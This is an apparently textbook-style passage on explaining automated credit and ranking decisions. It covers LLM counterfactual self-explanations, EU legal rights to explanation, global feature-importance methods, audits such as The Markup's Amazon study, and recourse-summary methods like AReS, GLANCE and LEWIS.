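Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a large language model that reads applications as text. Alice could ask the model what would have changed its decision. The reply might be fluent but wrong, because the model can write a plausible counterfactual without running a search. An auditor can check the reply by editing the application as the model suggests, submitting it in a fresh conversation and seeing whether the decision changes.

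Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar ran tests of this kind on several families of language models in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025). They found that some models had difficulty producing counterfactuals. When models did produce them, the models' later predictions often did not match the outcome the counterfactuals were meant to bring about.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models asked for a counterfactual usually made a change that altered the prediction but was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually made one too small to alter the prediction. Alice, for example, might be told that she needed an income of 100,000 euros and then, after asking for the minimum, that 41,000 would do. The first figure is valid but nearly useless to her, and she would be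 refused again if she reapplied with the second.

Language models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the failure rates may be out of date. The auditor can run the same check on the model she is auditing instead of relying on them.

### What the EU Court of Justice required

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell someone in Alice's position. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

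An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The company provided nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. The customer went back to court. An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the customer could check all this.

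The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that no such right was legally binding. Even if its system was complicated, the company had to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the customer could understand which of her data it used. It also had to explain why the assessment used to refuse her differed from the good score it had sent her.

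The judges did not require the company to give her its full algorithm, and they thought a description of every step would be no clearer than a complex formula. They said the Austrian court "could" find a counterfactual sufficiently clear, but they did not require one. Contrastive explanations are therefore permitted, but the judges did not say how many a company must give or who chooses them.

Alice's lender probably wouldn't satisfy the law by telling her only about the 5,000 euros of debt, because she still wouldn't know that the lender had used her postcode. It is safer to read the law as allowing a counterfactual to supplement a list of the data used, but not to replace it.

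A company cannot withhold an explanation simply by claiming trade secrecy. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied people access whenever access would endanger a trade secret.

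Legal experts have not settled on one kind of explanation that satisfies the GDPR. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and contrastive examples. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged how well an explanation met the law largely by whether it would help people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

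### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including credit scoring systems. A person has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

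The GDPR ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 of the EU AI Act can also apply when a loan officer uses a system's score to make the final decision. Article 86 does not mention alternatives, so a non-contrastive explanation could satisfy it. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

It is less clear whether Alice could use Article 86 today. The AI Act's *Article 86* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. For systems such as credit scoring, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms. The amendment did not change Article 86, and according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI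 Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their dates.

The right therefore seems to be formally in force already, but it depends on a classification whose rules do not yet apply. A court might reasonably decide that the right has little practical effect before December 2027. Even after that, the Act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. If Alice's lender kept its current formula, she might never be able to rely on Article 86 and would have to use the GDPR or the new consumer credit rules instead.

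## Explaining the whole system without a foil

Even if Alice's lender gave every refused applicant a correct explanation, an auditor who read them all might still not know how the lender treats applicants in general. If the auditor had the system's formula, she could quote it as a global explanation. Without it, she can estimate how much the system relies on each feature, plot how the output changes with a feature, or train a simpler model to imitate the whole system.

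### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's errors grow when someone scrambles one feature. With query access and a file of past applications, the auditor could measure it for postcodes as follows:

1. Compare the model's predictions with what happened, such as whether each borrower repaid, and calculate the average error.
2. Shuffle the postcodes among the applicants, leaving their incomes and debts alone.
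3. Submit the shuffled applications and calculate the average error again.
4. Repeat with other shuffles and average the results.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

reliance = error after shuffling / original error

A reliance of 2 means that the error doubles, and a reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature makes no difference to it.

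An auditor often can't measure a lender's errors, because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, but she can count how many decisions change when she shuffles postcodes among applicants. Suppose 30% of applicants live in listed postcodes, postcode is unrelated to income and debt, and 10% of applicants have an income and debt that would get them approved only at an unlisted postcode. Shuffling switches 42% of applicants between listed and unlisted postcodes (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) but changes only 4.2% of decisions. That makes postcodes look unimportant, even though the lender refuses 10% of applicants from listed postcodes because of where they live.

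Like LIME and SHAP, shuffling can produce applicants who could not exist. Fisher and colleagues offer a version that swaps values only between people who match on everything else, as Alice and Carol do. This measures the information a feature adds to the others. But matching pairs may be rare, and the method can miss a feature that the system uses heavily. If income and debt together revealed everyone's postcode, no matched pair would differ in postcode, and the measured reliance on postcode would be 1 even if the lender used only postcode.

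### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Permutation importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. A partial dependence plot does. For each value v of a feature, the auditor gives that value to all n applicants, leaves their other features (xᵢ) unchanged and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, xᵢ)

If the lender's applicants have an average income of 45,000 euros and an average debt of 10,000 euros, the plot for postcodes has two points, which show an average score of 6 at unlisted addresses and 4 at listed ones. If the lender returned only "approve" or "refuse", the plot would show the share of applicants approved.

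The method can go wrong when features are correlated. Suppose the lender takes 10 points off anyone who owes more than ten times their annual income, but no real applicant owes that much. To plot the average score at an income of 10,000 euros, the auditor would give that income to everyone, including someone who really earns 100,000 and owes 150,000. The rule would then lower the curve at low incomes even though it has never affected a real applicant.

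*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this problem. The auditor divides incomes into bands and submits each application twice, with the income at the bottom and then at the top of the applicant's own band. She averages the differences within each band, adds the averages up from the lowest band, and shifts the curve so that it is centred on zero. The person with the large debt would now have an income of perhaps 90,000 or 110,000 euros, and the rule would not apply. *Interpret-able feedback for AutoML systems* (2021) gives the exact definition, which replaces the bands with an integral:

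ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x | x = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the lowest observed value to v, and the expectation is the average effect of a tiny change among people whose value is z.

ALE also needs fewer queries. For 1,000 applicants and 20 income values, partial dependence takes 20,000 queries and ALE takes 2,000. But an auditor looking for dormant rules might prefer partial dependence, because the unrealistic applications it creates could trigger one.

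### When opposite effects cancel out

Suppose the lender adds a feature for self-employment, which raises the score by 1 for applicants over 40 and lowers it by 1 for everyone else. Half the applicants are over 40. If the auditor marks everyone as self-employed, the average score changes by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The partial dependence plot is flat, so she might report that self-employment has no effect, even though it changes every applicant's score.

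She can catch this mistake by drawing a separate line for each applicant, known as an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Half of the lines would rise by 1 and half would fall by 1. These curves need no extra queries, because she already has every applicant's scores from the partial dependence calculation. She could then colour the lines by age, debt or other features to find out what separates the two groups.

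Permutation importance would also detect it if she measured the size of each change, regardless of sign. If half the applicants in each age group were self-employed, a shuffle would change about half the scores by one point. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a treatment can be important for predicting patients' outcomes even if its average effect is zero.

### Partial dependence in fairness audits

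Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, doubt that partial dependence is good enough for a high-stakes fairness audit. One of their reasons is that effects can cancel out. They accept that ICE curves help somewhat with this problem, but their other reasons are harder to address.

One limitation is that the plots cover only the features a system receives. If the lender replaced postcodes with the supermarket where each applicant shops, the supermarket could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The auditor could plot the effect of supermarkets, but no plot would include ethnicity.

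The plots also depend on whose data the auditor uses. In a simulation of 2,000 job seekers by Hansen and Loftus, 63% of one gender and 23% of the other applied for a job. Among applicants with the same experience, the chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell for the other. A single curve for age would blend the two trends, so Hansen and Loftus drew one for each gender. Both curves used data only from applicants, and someone auditing a real employer would usually have no records of anyone else.

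Hansen and Loftus extend their doubts to all methods that work without access to a model's internal structure. This seems too broad, because even a copy of the model wouldn't reveal who had decided not to apply. The auditor lacks information about the population and how the company collected its data. Partial dependence, shown with ICE curves, is still a reasonable way to find out how a system responds to a feature it receives.

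### Surrogates that are wrong about a minority

To build a global surrogate, the auditor collects the system's inputs and outputs, trains a small decision tree to reproduce the outputs, and checks on new cases how often the tree agrees with the system. She can do this with recorded decisions alone, but query access lets her add kinds of applicants who are rare in the records.

A surrogate can agree with a system in most cases and still be wrong about every member of a small group. Suppose that 50 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are paid in a foreign currency, and the lender refuses all of them. A surrogate that uses only income, debt and postcode might approve all 50 and match the lender on the other 950, which would be 95% agreement.

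The remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each group, but the auditor has to think of the right groups first. *FairTree* (2026) describes an exploratory tool for finding groups that a model treats differently, and an auditor could use a similar search to find groups where a surrogate fails. Such searches also produce false alarms. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) warns about this when researchers test many features at once, and the same arithmetic applies to groups. An auditor who tests 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each should expect about one. A company could also abuse the choices involved in testing, and *FairTree* acknowledges that someone could hide unfairness by choosing a convenient measure of error.

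A surrogate can agree with the system on real cases and still behave differently on similar inputs. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a stricter test. For each case, the surrogate must match the system's output on the original input and on a stripped-down version that the system classifies the same way. It must also change its answer on a slightly altered version that the system classifies differently.

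On a dataset of astronomical objects, their neural network classified 99.7% of test cases correctly, and a tree trained to imitate it classified 92.9% correctly. So the two must have agreed on at least 92% of cases, yet the tree passed the stricter test on only 34%. On credit card data, the pass rate was below 5%. The researchers then built trees from the network's local explanations, which raised the rates to 49% and 7%. An auditor answering questions about individuals should therefore test the real system, even if she has a good surrogate.

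### Adding up local explanations

An auditor can also explain many decisions separately and combine the results, usually by averaging SHAP values. A plain average can be useless because positive and negative values cancel out. Measured against all applicants, postcode contributes −1.4 points for each person in a listed postcode and +0.6 for everyone else. If 30% of applicants live in listed postcodes, the average is zero. Analysts therefore usually average the absolute values, which gives 0.84 for postcode but doesn't show who gains and who loses.

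| Method | What the auditor needs | Queries for 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Past applications and query access | 1,000 per feature for each shuffle |
| Partial dependence | Past applications and query access | 20,000 per feature, with 20 values |
| Accumulated local effects | Past applications and query access | 2,000 per feature |
| Surrogate model | Recorded inputs and outputs | None |
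| Averaged SHAP values | Past applications and query access | 500,000, at 500 per explanation |

### Rule of Thumb

Rule of Thumb, the method proposed by Rawal and colleagues, also works from recorded inputs and outputs. It gives each feature of a case a positive or negative importance, as SHAP does, but it fits one model for the whole dataset instead of a new one for every case. Adding up the absolute values of each feature's importance across all cases gives a global explanation.

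The model is additive, which means that each feature contributes a number and the prediction depends on their sum:

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)), summing over the features j in J

C(x) is the system's output, G is a starting value for someone about whom nothing is known, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the importance of feature j having the value xⱼ. F turns the sum into a probability if the output is a category, and leaves it alone if the output is a number. The approximation should hold as well as possible for every set J of known features, including sets that leave out most of them. To fit the model, the auditor's software would:

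1. Take a recorded case and hide some of its features at random.
2. Predict the system's output from the features that remain.
3. Compare the prediction with the recorded output and adjust the importances to reduce the error.
4. Repeat with other cases and other hidden features.

Because Rule of Thumb hides features at random, each importance has to be informative whichever other features are known. The method also needs no new queries, because it hides features only from its own model, and the correct answer is still the output that the system gave to the complete application. SHAP needs the system's outputs for altered applications. For Alice's lender, if the features are independent, the importances equal her SHAP values measured against all applicants.

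Rawal and colleagues tested the method on the Indian court appeals model they had used to time SHAP. Law students had marked the passages they thought justified each judgment. The researchers removed cases that the model got wrong or that had unusable annotations, and explained 101 of the remaining 502. They rated each method by how well its importance scores separated marked passages from unmarked ones, giving longer passages more weight. A perfect rating is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

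| Method | Agreement with the law students |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients (needs the model's internals) | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random importances | 0.47 |

The lead over SHAP is small, and on a second measure it is smaller still, at 0.77 against 0.76. The test also can't show which explanation is most faithful to the model, because a model can reach the right verdict by relying on passages that no lawyer would choose. Rawal and colleagues say that a higher score here does not necessarily mean a better explanation. The difference in speed is much clearer. Fitting Rule of Thumb and producing the first explanation took 1,160 seconds, and each further explanation took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

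Rule of Thumb resisted the attack described earlier, in which a dishonest company trains its model to behave differently on artificial inputs. Because the method never submits artificial inputs, it ranked the sensitive feature first in at least 89% of cases in all ten experiments. Auditors can also use it to measure the importance of features that the system doesn't receive. When the researchers examined a language model that filtered résumés, they added each candidate's race, gender and political views to the data and found that they had negligible importance. An auditor of a lender could add ethnicity in the same way, which partly answers Hansen and Loftus's worry about proxies.

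### Predicting an output and causing it

Rule of Thumb measures how well a feature predicts the system's output, not whether the feature affects it. Suppose a lender bases its score only on whether an applicant's postcode is on a list, and everyone in those postcodes, but nobody else, uses the same local bank. The postcode and the bank then predict the score equally well. If the software hides each feature half of the time, the best fit gives each of them two-thirds of the postcode's real effect. A reader might think that changing banks would help, although the lender never looks at the applicant's bank. An auditor with query access could find out that the bank has no effect with one test application.

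The method can also miss a real cause. In the earlier example, self-employment raises half of the scores and lowers the other half, so knowing that someone is self-employed doesn't help predict their score unless their age is known too. An additive model can't represent this combination, so Rule of Thumb would give self-employment an importance of zero.

### The audit of Amazon's search results

The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) describes an audit by journalists who could see only what Amazon showed shoppers. They ran 11,342 popular searches in January 2021 and kept the 3,492 whose first page included Amazon's own brands or brands sold only on Amazon. These products made up 5.8% of the listings but appeared first in 19.5% of the searches. Competing brands appeared first about as often, in 20.8% of the searches, but made up 76.9% of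 the listings.

To find out what distinguished the top-ranked products, the journalists took 1,415 pairs of products that ranked first and second, leaving out sponsored ones. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by majority vote, to pick the higher-ranked product from seven features, one of which was a random number included as a control. The forest was right 73.2% of the time. When it was retrained without the feature for Amazon brands, it was right 63.5% of the time, while removing any other feature lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. A forest trained only on whether each product was an Amazon brand was right 70.7% of the time.

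Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit with five imitation models, all about equally accurate on their test data. The table gives each feature's share of the total importance in each model:

| Imitation model | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Number of reviews | Sold by Amazon | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with The Markup's settings | 69% | 85.3% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Random forest with default settings | 69% | 25.5% | 24.6% | 8.2% | 23.3% |
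| Logistic regression | 71% | 65.0% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| Logistic regression that drops weak features | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression that shrinks all weights | 69% | 58.7% | 3.2% | 24.5% | 1.8% |

SHAP and LIME explanations also varied with the imitation model used. Rawal and colleagues argue that this undermines any audit that relies on an imitation, because the company can produce an equally accurate one with a different explanation. Rule of Thumb, which needs no separate imitation model, usually ranked being an Amazon brand as the most important factor and often ranked being sold by Amazon second.

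The table is less damaging to The Markup than this suggests. All five models ranked being an Amazon brand as the most important factor, so the main finding still holds. An auditor would also have good reason to reject the default forest, which gave almost a quarter of the importance to a random number that can't have influenced Amazon. Some of the variation may arise because the researchers measured importance differently for forests and regressions. Two of the regressions also ranked being sold by Amazon second, so its importance was visible without Rule of Thumb.

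Rule of Thumb gives one answer partly because its designers chose one form of model in advance. A company could presumably object to that choice too. Fisher and colleagues suggest reporting a feature's highest and lowest importance among all models that predict well. In the table, the range is 25.5% to 100% for Amazon brands and 0% to 24.5% for being sold by Amazon. An auditor could state confidently that the brand predicts the ranking, but not that the seller does. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends this approach to several types of model at once and plots every model's importances as a cloud of points.

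Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and concluded that race and sex were probably not the main factors in its scores. They had to assume that at least one of their models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did, which outsiders can't check.

None of these models proves that Amazon deliberately favoured its own brands. The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021) reports that Amazon denied doing so and had told Congress in 2019 that its ownership of a brand did not affect search results. The journalists had only limited data on clicks and none on returns or actual sales. If Amazon ranked products by sales and its own brands sold well, brand ownership would predict the ranking without causing it.

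In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay report evidence against this explanation. They recorded real shoppers' searches through a browser extension and found that Amazon's brands ranked above products with similar observable characteristics. The products may still have differed in ways that only Amazon could see. A regulator might not have to establish whether they did, because, as Rawal and colleagues point out, competition law does not always require proof of causation.

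### What a musician could learn about a recommender

People who supply films, songs or products to a platform often want to know why so few users see their items. In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) try to answer this with a global surrogate, a model trained to predict an item's exposure from features such as its popularity, its release year and how often it appears in the histories of users with similar tastes. They define exposure as the share of users who have the item among their top ten recommendations.

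The tests covered three recommenders on a film dataset and a music dataset. The surrogates accounted for 83% to 93% of the variation in exposure, but the main factor depended on the recommender. On films, two of the recommenders relied mostly on what similar users had watched, while the third relied mostly on popularity. On music, popularity was the main factor for two of them.

A musician whose songs rarely appear could learn from this that the recommender mostly promotes songs that many people have already played. This is more specific than the description of main parameters that EU law requires. She could also learn that a song's energy and the amount of singing in it, which are among the few features she controls, hardly matter. Varasteh and Burke concede that their explanations are better for diagnosis than for advice, although the platform could act on them by changing how it ranks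 songs.

The surrogates' accuracy may be partly an artefact. Several features, including the one about similar users, describe only the people who received the item as a recommendation, and Varasteh and Burke set these features to zero for items that nobody received. A zero therefore shows that an item had no exposure, but not why. They reply that they only want to describe who receives an item, and that some features built in this way turned out not to matter. But a surrogate needs only one such feature to identify the items that nobody received, so the others could be unimportant even if the accuracy is partly an artefact. The findings about popularity are safer, because popularity doesn't depend on who received the recommendation. An auditor could test the other findings by retraining the surrogate with only popularity and the properties of the items themselves, and checking how much accuracy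 it lost.

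## Explaining the whole system by contrast

An auditor can learn from an importance score that the lender relies on postcodes, but not how many of the people it refused would have got loans at another address. To find out, she has to state a contrast for a whole population, by asking what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the people it refused. Since 2020 researchers have built methods that look for a few changes that would get many people approved, instead of a separate counterfactual for each person. The results describe shares of a real population, so they can have exceptions.

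### Nine refused applicants

Suppose the lender has refused nine people, each of whom owes at least 12,000 euros. Four live in unlisted postcodes and five in listed ones. The score falls by 3 points for every 10,000 euros of debt, so a person has to pay off about 3,333 euros for each point they are short.

| | Unlisted postcodes | Listed postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Points short of the pass mark | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 |
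| Approved after cutting debt by 5,000 euros | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Average cut in debt needed | About 4,583 euros | 8,000 euros |
| Approved after changing only the postcode | – | 2 of 5 |

The same cut in debt helps 75% of people in other postcodes but only 20% of those in listed postcodes, who have to pay off 3,417 euros more on average. This disparity doesn't prove that the lender penalises people for their postcode. A lender that ignored postcodes would produce the same debt figures if the five people in listed postcodes had low enough incomes or large enough debts.

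Changing only the postcode leaves income and debt the same, so the postcode must be why the two people who would then get loans were refused. The other three would still be refused, but without the two-point penalty they would fall short by only 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points, and would each need to pay off at most 5,000 euros instead of at least 8,333. Counting zero for the two people approved, the average debt cut the group needs would drop from 8,000 euros to 2,000. That is well below the 4,583 that people elsewhere need, so the penalty accounts for more than the whole gap between the two groups.

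These figures leave out everyone the lender approved, which can hide harm. Suppose the penalty also led the lender to refuse ten more people in listed postcodes, who each missed approval by only 0.1 points. The average cut for the group would fall to about 2,889 euros, so the group would seem better off even though the lender had refused more of its members. An auditor should report refusal rates next to any such average.

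### Rules of recourse

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced the earliest of these methods, AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), for people deciding whether a model is fit to deploy. AReS produces two-level rules, in which the outer level defines a subgroup and the inner level specifies a change, such as "Among people in listed postcodes: if debt is above 10,000 euros, reduce it to 10,000 or less." The auditor can choose which features define the subgroups. AReS then searches for a small set of rules that work, apply to many people and require small changes to features that are easy to change.

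Someone has to judge how hard each feature is to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest showing experts two features at a time, asking which is harder to change, and using the answers to calculate a difficulty score for each feature. In their experiments, they used random numbers in place of experts.

An auditor can judge such a summary by three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of refused people to whom the summary offers a change.
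- **Effectiveness** is the share of refused people whose decisions the change would actually reverse.
- **Cost** is the size of the change, often averaged over only the people whose decisions it reverses.

"Cut debt by 5,000 euros" has 100% coverage of the nine applicants because it offers each of them a change, but its effectiveness is only 44%. Some researchers call effectiveness "coverage", so readers may need to check which measure a report uses.

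The average cost is easy to misread because it includes only the people who succeed. Suppose nobody can pay off more than 5,000 euros, and each person pays off only as much as they need. In unlisted postcodes, three people succeed, paying off 1,667, 3,333 and 5,000 euros, an average of 3,333. In listed postcodes, one person succeeds, paying off 3,333 euros. The averages are identical, so an auditor who looked only at cost would find no disparity.

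### One direction for everyone

A fixed change has to be large enough for the person furthest from approval, so it is larger than everyone else needs. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) avoids this by fixing only the direction of the change. A refused person x becomes x + kδ, where δ is the same for everyone and k is the smallest number that gets that person approved. For the nine applicants, δ could be "less debt" and k would be the amount each person has to pay off.

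The software finds a direction by generating many random changes of equal size, counting how many refusals each would reverse, and keeping the one that would reverse the most. It then scales that change up or down for each person. Ley and colleagues prove that scaling also works for categorical features. For these features, the change is a list of if-then rules, and increasing the scaling factor k adds rules one at a time. In their example from German credit data, moving people to the best category of account status reversed 81.2% of refusals. Adding changes to telephone and employment status brought the total to 93.9%.

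GLOBE-CE can return several directions, because one may not suit everyone. Dan, who earns 10,000 euros, would not get a loan even if he paid off all his debt, so he needs a direction that includes more income.

### A few changes for several groups

GLANCE, by Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), returns a small number of fixed changes. One version works by merging groups:

1. Sort the refused people into many small groups with similar features.
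2. For the average member of each group, find several different changes that would reverse the decision.
3. Merge the two groups that are most alike in their features and suggested changes taken together, and repeat until only a few groups remain.
4. For each remaining group, keep the suggested change that reverses the most decisions.

GLANCE compares the suggested changes as well as the people, so it can group applicants who look different but need similar changes. Kavouras and colleagues also point out that the best shared change may be a compromise that isn't the best one for any individual. Choosing from a list of everyone's individual counterfactuals could therefore miss it.

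Each person can either choose the cheapest change that works for them or receive the one assigned to their group. A second version of GLANCE assigns changes with a decision tree, and the auditor can choose which features the tree uses. Each of these explanations would get all nine applicants a loan:

| Form of explanation | Debt to pay off | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed change | 11,667 euros | 11,667 euros |
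| One change for each type of postcode | 8,333 euros (unlisted) or 11,667 (listed) | 10,185 euros |
| Two changes to choose from | 5,000 or 11,667 euros | 8,704 euros |
| One direction | As much as each person needs | 6,481 euros |

The change for each type of postcode is the second most demanding on average, but it is probably the most useful to an auditor because it shows the two groups' requirements side by side.

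*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOGAR, which also assigns one change to each branch of a small tree. Most earlier methods return a single answer that balances cost against effectiveness in a way the user may not have chosen. SOGAR returns every tree, up to a chosen size, that no other tree beats on both. For example, asking all nine applicants to pay off 5,000 euros is not enough for five of them, while asking for 11,667 is enough for everyone but costs more than twice as much. If these were the only options, SOGAR would return both, because neither is better on both counts.

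Chatzis and colleagues count the size of everyone's change, including changes that fail, which avoids the misleading averages described above. They measure size by the largest shift in a person's percentile rank on any one feature, so moving from the 80th percentile of debt to the 50th counts as 0.3.

### Where single rules fail

In July 2026 Furman and colleagues published the results of their CEL benchmark, which compares 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions. Researchers use one of these datasets, Adult, to predict from US census records who earns more than 50,000 dollars. The changes AReS recommended reversed only 17% of the unfavourable predictions on Adult. GLANCE, which works with subgroups, succeeded about as often as methods that search for a separate counterfactual for each person.

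Kavouras and colleagues had found a similar gap. When they limited each method to four changes, a faster version of AReS reversed between 6% and 12% of unfavourable predictions on the same dataset, depending on the model, while both versions of GLANCE reversed more than 99%. The changes from the faster AReS were often smaller, but the comparison is unfair because the few people it helps tend to be already close to a favourable decision.

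Furman and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that purely global rules are ineffective, because the problem seems to be applying a fixed change to everyone rather than using a global explanation. GLOBE-CE, and GLANCE with everyone in a single group, also reversed nearly all the decisions, which Furman and colleagues attribute to letting the size of the change vary. Dividing people into subgroups doesn't guarantee success either. T-CREx, another subgroup method in the benchmark, suggested smaller and more realistic changes than GLANCE but rarely reversed the decision.

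A method can also reverse nearly every decision by asking for enormous changes. Chatzis and colleagues compared several methods on German credit data, with these results for one of the models:

| Method | Cost | Decisions not reversed |
|---|---|---|
| AReS | 0.19 | 65% |
| GLOBE-CE | 0.91 | 23% |
| GLANCE | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| SOGAR | 0.11 | 3% |

A recommendation with a cost of 0.91 is like telling someone with one of the largest debts in the country to reduce it to one of the smallest. On the Adult dataset, GLOBE-CE reversed every decision, but at a cost of 0.97 or more. The comparison favours SOGAR somewhat, because Chatzis and colleagues reported whichever of its trees had the lowest sum of cost and failures, and because several of the other methods were designed for different measures of cost.

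### Spotting bias in a summary

Summaries can help people notice discrimination they would miss in individual explanations. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as other people, and showed explanations of it to 21 participants. Of those who saw the AReS summary, 90% noticed a bias and 70% described it correctly. Of the ten who saw averaged individual explanations, two noticed a bias and none described it correctly. The summary had no advantage in one of two follow-up tests, where 88.9% of each group noticed the bias in a logistic regression model.

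Ley and colleagues found a case where AReS misled people. Their model set stricter rules for women, but 90% of the women it rejected needed only one easy change, while 90% of the rejected men needed a change twice as difficult. Seven of the eight people who saw the AReS summary reported a bias in recourse, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight who saw the GLOBE-CE summary described it correctly, because that summary also showed how many people each rule applied to. The samples are tiny, but it is sensible to conclude that a rule can look harsh and affect almost nobody.

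A bad search can also create or conceal a disparity. If the software finds the easiest change for one group but an unnecessarily hard one for another, the groups will appear to face different requirements even when they don't. The same error in the other direction can hide a real difference. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can make both mistakes, especially for groups with few members in the data. They recommend running it several times with different settings and showing how often each rule works.

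Trying many summaries gives a more reliable picture than trying one. Chatzis and colleagues examined a model trained on the Adult dataset that gave unfavourable predictions to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. SOGAR found 4,142 trees, and in 96.4% of them the sum of cost and failures was higher for women, mostly because the changes failed more often for them. The gap was narrowest among trees whose changes had a very low cost or almost always worked. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE tend to produce explanations whose changes almost always work, so an auditor using either might underestimate the disparity.

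The 96.4% does not measure statistical confidence, since all 4,142 trees describe the same people and the same model. Part of the gap may come from the trees rather than the model. Men made up 56% of the people with unfavourable predictions, so a change chosen to suit the whole group might suit men better. An auditor could check this by building separate trees for women and men.

### How necessary and how sufficient an attribute is

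Searching for a shared change shows what would help people, but an auditor may want to know how much one attribute matters to the decisions about everyone. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, express this as a set of probabilities. They named their system LEWIS after David Lewis, the philosopher whose rule for choosing causes Lipton criticised.

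Let x be the better value of an attribute (an unlisted postcode) and x′ the worse one (a listed postcode). Let o be approval and o′ refusal, and let k be whatever else we specify about the people concerned. LEWIS calculates three scores:

- **Necessity**, Pr(o′ if x′ | x, o, k), is the share of approved people with x whom the system would have refused if they had x′.
- **Sufficiency**, Pr(o if x | x′, o′, k), is the share of refused people with x′ whom the system would have approved if they had x.
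- **Necessity and sufficiency**, Pr(o if x, and o′ if x′ | k), is the share of all the people concerned whom the system would approve with x and refuse with x′.

The choice of k sets the scope of the explanation. If k includes everything about Alice, the sufficiency of an unlisted postcode is 100%, because living in one would have got her the loan. If k covers the five refused applicants in listed postcodes, it is 40%. If k is empty, the scores describe the whole population.

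Suppose the lender would approve 60% of its applicants in any postcode, refuse 30% in any postcode, and approve the remaining 10% only in an unlisted one. Suppose also that postcode is unrelated to income and debt. The necessity of an unlisted postcode is then 10/70, or about 14%, because most people approved in unlisted postcodes would also have been approved in listed ones. Its sufficiency is 10/40, or 25%, and the combined score is 10%. The sufficiency score is the most relevant to a complaint about refusals, since a quarter of the people refused in listed postcodes would have been approved in an unlisted one.

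### What LEWIS assumes

LEWIS can estimate these scores from past decisions, without submitting any test applications. In this example it would take the approval rate in listed postcodes (60%) and the rate among people with the same incomes and debts in unlisted postcodes (70%). The sufficiency score is the difference divided by the refusal rate in listed postcodes:

(0.7 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.25

This works only if the auditor has a causal diagram showing which attributes affect which others. She also needs data on enough attributes to rule out other explanations for the difference in approval rates, a condition known as the backdoor criterion. If family wealth affects both where people live and how much they earn, and she has no data on it, LEWIS may attribute some of the effect of wealth to the postcode.

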